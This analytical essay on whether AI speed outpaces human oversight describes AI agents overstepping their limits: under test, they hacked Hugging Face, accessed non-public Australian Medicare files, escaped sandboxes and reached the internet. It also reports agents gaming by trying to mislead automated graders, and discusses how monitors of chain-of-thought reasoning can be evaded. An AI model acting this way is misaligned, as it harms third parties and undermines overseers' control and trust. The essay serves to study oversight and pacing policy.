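The first alarm came 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff who investigated it connected the activity to the correct test and had the chance to stop it, but they didn't recognise how serious it was. This looks mainly like a failure of understanding. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a company that tests hacking will get many alarms about apparent hacking, and it would finish few tests if it stopped for every one, so the staff may have made a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

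Outsiders cannot easily judge this because OpenAI limited the independent investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The explanation of what happened in June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

After the attack, neither company had the full story. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By OpenAI's account, it asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, an irony that Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models three days later, when its investigation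 found stolen Hugging Face credentials and it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them.

Slow reactions did matter on 19 July. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alarm and the first steps to shut down the tests, enough time for about 900 actions at the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face. During those hours the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had also needed time to respond. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, and a Chinese AI model helped the defenders.

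### The Medicare files

The other incident was smaller but went unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI had given an agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent gained unauthorised access to a government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but said that its models had also accessed the systems of three other Australian public bodies.

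OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI sent its warning to an e-mail address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw and took the website offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

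| Delay | Length | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm at OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face | 14 days | Staff misjudged what they saw |
| Alarm on 19 July to the start of the shutdown | 5.6 hours | Slow response |
| Access to the Medicare files to discovery by OpenAI | 54 days | Nobody was looking, and there were too many runs to read |
| Discovery to OpenAI's e-mail | 30 days | OpenAI's own procedures |
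| E-mail to its first reading | 35.5 hours | An inbox that staff checked once a day |
| First reading to the website going offline | 4 days | A weekend, then checks on whether the flaw was real |

The number of runs partly explains the 54 days. OpenAI found the incident in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person who spent one second on each run would need about 32 years to check a billion. Yet OpenAI found the Medicare access about three weeks after it traced the Hugging Face attack, once it had a reason to search. Before then, its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on agents that write code inside the company, not on research runs like this one. There were too many runs for people to read, but that didn't rule out an automated search in June.

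OpenAI said it spent the following month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent's speed doesn't explain that delay. It was reasonable for OpenAI to check the facts before blaming its own software for a break-in, but an early warning would have let the Australian government start checking too. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better. The government also didn't detect the intrusion itself, and the official investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

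Neither incident is good evidence that machines have become too quick for people to supervise, because OpenAI and the Australian government might have been just as slow if a human hacker had spent a week on the same break-in. Article 14 probably wouldn't have helped, since it covers high-risk systems in use and both incidents happened during OpenAI's internal training and tests.

Defenders of premise 3 can still cite these dates. People and institutions needed days or weeks to deal with slow events that did limited damage, so they would presumably be too late for something quick and destructive. Speed didn't defeat oversight directly, but it did make oversight harder by increasing the number of runs to search. A company whose agents worked at human speed would have had far fewer.

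### AI systems that watch AI systems

The most natural response is to use AI to monitor the agents. OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, at any hour if the alarm is severe. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

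If everything goes to plan, agents that work at the pace of the Hugging Face attack could take about 160 actions in that hour, compared with about 900 in the time OpenAI needed on 19 July. The rule about pausing may be even more valuable than the quicker alarm, because staff would have to be convinced that a test was safe before letting it continue. In June, they let the test continue because they weren't convinced it was dangerous.

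OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded its monitoring after learning of the break-in, and a monitor looks better on an attack its designers already know about. An earlier warning might also have met the same response as the one on 27 June.

OpenAI does not give this monitor's false alarm rate, which is crucial at this scale. Suppose that 1,000 out of a billion runs are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. It raises about 1,000,900 alarms, of which 900 are real. If a person needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes more than 40 working years, so even a monitor that works at machine speed can leave people with the backlog it was meant to remove. Staff who find a real problem in fewer than one alarm in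 a thousand will also soon stop expecting one.

The company could add another monitor. If each misses 10% of dangerous runs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. But two models that learned from similar data, perhaps at the same company, are likely to overlook some of the same things. If half of the runs that fool one monitor also fool the other, the pair misses 5%. If they share all their blind spots, the second monitor adds nothing except cost. A monitor from a different developer, or a simple program that counts unusual network connections, may be less capable overall and still catch more of what the first one misses.

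Agents may also try to deceive the systems that check them. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to mislead the automated graders that scored their work, though it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed altered the records that graders and monitors use. The attempts were easier to find because the agents wrote quite openly about them in their chains of thought. Monitors that rely on this would become much less useful if future models stopped writing down what they were doing.

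AI monitors are still useful, because without them nobody would look at most of the billions of runs, and they can help people understand the runs they do look at. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% also checked whether the comments that AI had posted were valid, so although AI saved them some reading, it also gave them comments to review.

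People can check a monitor by planting dangerous runs and counting how many it catches, without rereading everything it reads. If it catches all of 300 random examples of one kind of dangerous run, they can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of runs of that kind. This test covers only the kinds of danger that people thought to plant. Before May 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff had little reason to plant a run in which agents on separate tasks began leaving messages for one another.

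## Whether control requires keeping up

Premise 4 of the speed argument is that things are likely to go badly if people stop choosing what happens, but people can still have a say over the actions of someone faster than they are. Most shareholders in an airline, for example, vote at one meeting a year, if at all, and the staff make millions of decisions in between. Few would say that the shareholders have therefore lost control of the company.

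### Slow principals

Economists call someone who hands a task to another person a principal and the other person an agent, though "delegate" avoids confusion with AI agents. Principals are often slower than their delegates and know less about the work, which is usually why they delegate it.

For more than two centuries, the US Congress has controlled an army that can act much faster than it can. A general can give an order in seconds, while Congress may argue about a budget for months. Congress doesn't have to act quickly to keep this power, because the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and the money runs out unless Congress votes for more.

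Delegation works only if the delegate's aims are close enough to the principal's, and the principal can see the results and dismiss the delegate. The British bank Barings met only the last of these conditions. From 1992, its trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid his losses in a secret account. He also ran the office that recorded his trades, so managers in London saw profits. The bank could have dismissed him at any time, but it saw no reason to until February 1995, when it collapsed with losses of £827 million.

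The threat of dismissal can partly make up for a difference in aims. Suppose a delegate cares only about personal gain. Cheating would bring in G, dismissal would cost V in future pay, and the chance of discovery is q. Honesty pays as long as

q × V > G

If V is £1 million and q is 20%, the delegate will pass up any fraud worth less than £200,000.

Speed affects this formula mainly through V. If a delegate acts so fast that the principal finds out what it did only when dismissal is no longer possible, V is zero and the threat of dismissal has no deterrent effect. A slow principal can therefore control a fast delegate, as long as nothing the delegate does between checks removes the principal's ability to respond.

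Faster delegates may need more frequent checks. If owners are content with a year of management between meetings, managers who worked 100 times as fast would get through a year's work in

365 / 100 = 3.65 days

At a speed ratio of 23, a year of work would take 16 days. A board of directors could meet every 16 days, but thousands of shareholders could not. However, the amount of work is only a rough guide to the danger. A year of routine management seldom ruins a sound company, while Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

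### How far AI meets the conditions

Developers can shape a model's aims through training, which no employer can do with a manager, but they don't yet do it reliably. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to succeed in a test, in a way nobody at OpenAI wanted. A human manager also already has a conscience and a fear of prison, while an AI system may have neither. The threat of dismissal won't deter a system that doesn't care about its future, and it gives one that does care a reason to prevent the dismissal.

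How easily people can judge an AI system's results depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof, but a hospital may need years to find out whether a staffing plan was good. Slow feedback is a bigger problem when the system is fast, because it makes many more plans before anyone learns how the first one turned out.

The power to dismiss is the condition that AI meets best today. A company can switch off a model without notice or severance pay, though this may be difficult if its work depends on the model. Replacing one copy of a model with another also won't remove a fault they share, whereas a new human manager would make different mistakes.

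People also have to keep an AI system where they can switch it off. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. People can switch off an AI system, but that ability depends on software whose flaws an agent may find before the staff do.

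### Speed without a motive

Speed does not give a system a motive to harm anyone. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than any accountant, yet it has no motives at all. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how solving problems faster could make a system superhuman if it lacked empathy and moral intelligence. She objected to the word "superhuman" but agreed with Bengio that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and weapons is dangerous.

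The objection works against anyone who treats speed itself as a threat. But premise 4 doesn't require a hostile machine, because accidents also do harm. If each decision carries a chance q of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in N decisions is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose q, the risk per decision, is one in a million. An organisation that makes 1,000 such decisions a year runs a risk of 0.1% a year. If AI lets it make 100,000 equally risky decisions a year, the risk rises to about 9.5% a year, although nobody has become more careless or malicious.

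The faster organisation also gets 100 times as many benefits, so its risk per benefit is no higher, but it has less time to learn from its mistakes. Suppose one decision in 10,000 leads to a near miss. At 1,000 decisions a year, a near miss happens about once a decade, so a six-month inquiry can finish long before the next one. At 100,000 decisions a year, about five more near misses happen before the inquiry finishes.

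A faster system therefore does more of whatever it already tends to do. Premise 4 depends on a separate claim, that AI systems make serious mistakes or have the wrong aims, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for it.

### Whether steering matters

AI Impacts also doubts premise 4 because deliberate steering may never have mattered much to survival. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or the fall in birth rates that followed it, and most people today live longer and more comfortably than people did in 1750. The Soviet government tried much harder than most to direct its whole economy, and it got worse results than countries that left more to markets.

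This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it comes only from survivors, since a civilisation that drifted into ruin would have left no one to report it. Steering has also clearly helped in some cases. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. Customers would probably not have stopped buying those chemicals soon enough on their own.

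Unplanned change may also have gone fairly well because it depended on people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had some reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reason would weaken if AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and fought the wars. If they are right, the success of unplanned change over the past two centuries is weak evidence of how it would go in an economy that no longer needs people.

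Premise 4 therefore seems too strong if "likely" means "almost certain". It is easier to defend as the claim that people who can't correct the course of events are taking a risk, because they are relying on that course already being good.

### Limits set in advance

People who accept the speed argument could respond by setting limits in advance, delegating to AI they trust, using AI advice to decide faster, or slowing AI down.

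A limit set in advance works at machine speed, as the trading halts do, because people have already made the decision. Amodei has suggested checkpoints for new models, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

Permissions could also expire, like the US Army's funding. A company might give an agent access to its bank account until Friday, after which the access ends unless a manager renews it. This works even if nobody notices a fault. But managers may start to approve renewals without reading them.

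But people can only forbid what they can foresee, and Conitzer's imaginary ants could not foresee anteater farms. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem by excluding everything nobody thought of, including good ideas. An agent that may order medicine only from three approved suppliers can't turn to a fourth during a shortage, and it could still do harm by cancelling orders with those three. Limits set in advance seem most useful for jobs that require only a few kinds of action, but general-purpose agents are valuable for jobs that require many.

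### Delegation to trustworthy AI

A patient under anaesthetic can't supervise the surgeon. The patient chooses the surgeon beforehand and judges the result afterwards, and few people would call this a loss of control. People might similarly hand fast decisions to an AI system they had good reason to trust, for example by letting it defend a country's networks against attacks that end within minutes.

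MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a superintelligence with the right aims could solve some but not all of the problems that fast progress creates. Some problems will arrive before such a system exists. Some solutions also have to come early, such as an agreement to share power once AI has overtaken people. A group that already has the most powerful AI would presumably see less reason to sign one.

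The main difficulty is establishing that a system deserves trust. A good record gives less reassurance than it seems to. If a system makes n decisions without a disaster, an observer can be 95% confident that the rate of disasters is below about 3/n, provided that future decisions resemble past ones. After 10,000 clean decisions, the limit is

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

If the system then makes a million decisions a year, its record is still compatible with up to 300 disasters a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would take three million decisions without a disaster. A fast system could make that many in simulation, so its speed helps the testers. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and in that case more tests of the same kind won't help.

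OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised a different doubt in a November 2026 memo. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). They want shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

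A surgical patient wakes up after a few hours and can find another doctor. Delegating to AI is much easier to defend when people can also revoke it. If they can't, they are relying entirely on their initial judgment.

### Human decisions with AI advice

AI can also shorten the work that comes before a decision. Suppose a health minister takes ten days to respond to an outbreak, eight to collect and analyse data and two to discuss the response. If AI does both the collection and the analysis in eight hours, the minister can respond in about two and a third days, more than four times as fast, and still have two days for discussion.

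An adviser may end up making the decision. A minister who receives one page with three options has accepted someone else's judgment about what to leave out, and the faster the minister has to choose, the less chance he or she has to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that military commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless there are clear rules on which decisions must stay with people.

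Liao also said that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. If both sides do this, neither gains any time to think. AI advice helps most when a natural process sets the deadline, as in an outbreak, because a government's use of AI doesn't make the virus spread faster.

### Slower AI

Slowing AI down can mean limiting how fast it operates or how fast it is developed. A company can slow its agents, for example by making them wait between actions. This gives overseers more time but removes much of the reason for using agents. Governments and developers can also slow development, which doesn't make present systems any slower but gives people longer to prepare for the next ones. Most of the debate in 2026 was about the pace of development.

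Amodei made the best-known case for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

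Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. In his view, by 2026 AI had become dangerous enough to study but was not yet too dangerous to correct, although nobody can be sure how long this will last.

In a follow-up essay in November, he proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A wait of 90 days would allow at most

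365 / 90 ≈ 4

generations of models a year, and a wait of 60 days about six. The law would put a floor under the time between generations, which is what prevents infinitely many of them from fitting into a finite period. It would not limit how much better each one is than the last. Since developers already take months to produce a new model, the wait would matter most if AI began to shorten that cycle drastically.

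Slowing down also has drawbacks. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases, and his father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan, because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. He may well be right about some of the rules. An exemption for small companies would reduce the problem, but supporters of regulation worry about small models too, since people can download and alter them.

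John Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that a disaster could provoke public anger and excessive regulation, which might delay AI more than careful development would have. That is plausible, but it gives each company less reason to be careful than it gives the industry as a whole, because one company's accident can bring strict rules on all of them.

### The competition argument

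Competition is the most serious objection to slower AI, and it also applies to human approval. Suppose two companies each ask a person to approve important decisions. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops it | 4 | 2 |

The company gains by dropping approval whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and each gets 2 instead of 3. Neither wanted this result, but neither can avoid it by keeping approval on its own.

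People would probably leave the process one step at a time. For example, a project might need one hour of machine work and five human approvals that each take an eight-hour working day.

| Approvals left | Total time | Speed-up from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 hours | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 33 hours | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 25 hours | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 17 hours | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 9 hours | 9 times |
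| 0 | 1 hour | |

Removing the first approval barely speeds up the project, so a company might not think it worth the risk, but removing the last makes it nine times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the speedup from removing a step depends on that step's share of the total time, so the pressure to remove the remaining people grows as others leave, even though each of them takes no longer than before.

Something like this happened in airline cockpits. In the 1950s, a long-distance airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the end of the 1980s, new airliners generally needed only the two pilots. Flying became much safer over the same period, so removing people isn't always dangerous. The reductions stopped at two because regulators require all competing airlines to have two pilots on large passenger aircraft.

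The argument is weaker where customers care about something other than speed. A bank that takes an extra day to decide on a loan loses some business, but one whose agent empties its customers' accounts loses far more. In such a market, the 4 in the table may be a 2 and the 2 a 0. Keeping human approval would then be the better choice whatever the rival does.

The pressure to keep up is stronger between countries, because no regulator can give orders to both sides. Thornhill quotes Trump as writing, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" A government that believes this will see any delay as a step towards defeat.

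### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a case for pausing only with a significant lead, since a company that stops while it is behind may lose its influence without slowing the leader. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted this rule, at most one would pause at a time, and none would pause in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

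In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

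OpenAI slowed down twice soon afterwards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It ended that pause on 1 October, after tightening its security and cutting off internet access, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

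Anthropic's slowdown came later and had a different cause. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new model before using that model to research the next one's abilities. The company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety work and fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

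| Slowdown | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | A model escaped its sandbox |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A model gained access to the internet |
| Anthropic, next flagship model | At least 6 weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic, wait after each new model | 14 days | A trial of a general rule |

These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, then in 11 days it grows by a factor of

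2^(11/122) ≈ 1.06

or 6%, far less than the uncertainty in any single measurement. In six weeks it grows by about 27%. Even these figures overstate the effect, because other companies kept working and each company could continue some research during its own delay. But OpenAI did not stop in September in order to hold back the frontier. It stopped to repair its security, and for that purpose 11 days were enough to find and fix flaws that nobody had known about.

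### Support and opposition

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Evaluators come first because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing whether companies obey it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared.

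Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. It is less convincing as a general policy, because the company that takes a risk doesn't bear all of the consequences. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

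Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only control AI needed. At the summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, but also that "we have to watch it". Even a strong and smart president could personally review very few of the billions of tests that the industry runs.

Some critics think Amodei asked for too little. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors will copy, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set this example, which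 leads others to race as well. He doubts that even Anthropic's safety standards are nearly good enough, and if they aren't, spreading them wouldn't justify the extra speed.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments held their first AI talks in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. They agreed to continue the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents.

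In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that such a channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A channel like this could shorten the detection delay, which would be valuable after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not slow AI development.

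Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four aims for the dialogue, none of which is a slower pace: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel.

The main result Bessent announced after the summit was an understanding that people should be involved in military decisions, but according to VOA, no written statement from the summit included it. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead over China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

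The dialogue has continued, but it has not produced a limit on development, and the rivalry makes one hard to reach. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. An agreement to slow down would require China to accept second place for longer and the United States to trust that China wasn't secretly continuing development.

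### A chosen pace or an interrupted one

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop training, fix a problem and start again without collapsing. But OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, and it had not chosen a slower pace overall. Pausing after the first serious accident won't help if the accident can't be undone.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that companies can choose their pace. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it, and the 14-day wait is a general rule that applies before anyone has found a problem. But outsiders must rely mostly on his account of the reasons, and Anthropic can end both the delay and the rule at any time. In February, the company had already shown that it was willing to weaken a commitment that competition made hard to keep.

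Nobody has yet chosen a pace for frontier AI development as a whole. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. This is limited evidence of failure, because legislatures usually take longer than that. The European Union took 39 months over its AI Act, so new laws may still come.

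Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block training runs and releases, because only a law would bind companies that won't accept checks voluntarily. Such a law would remove the advantage an American company gains by skipping a check its rivals make, as the two-pilot rule does for airlines. It would not bind companies in China.
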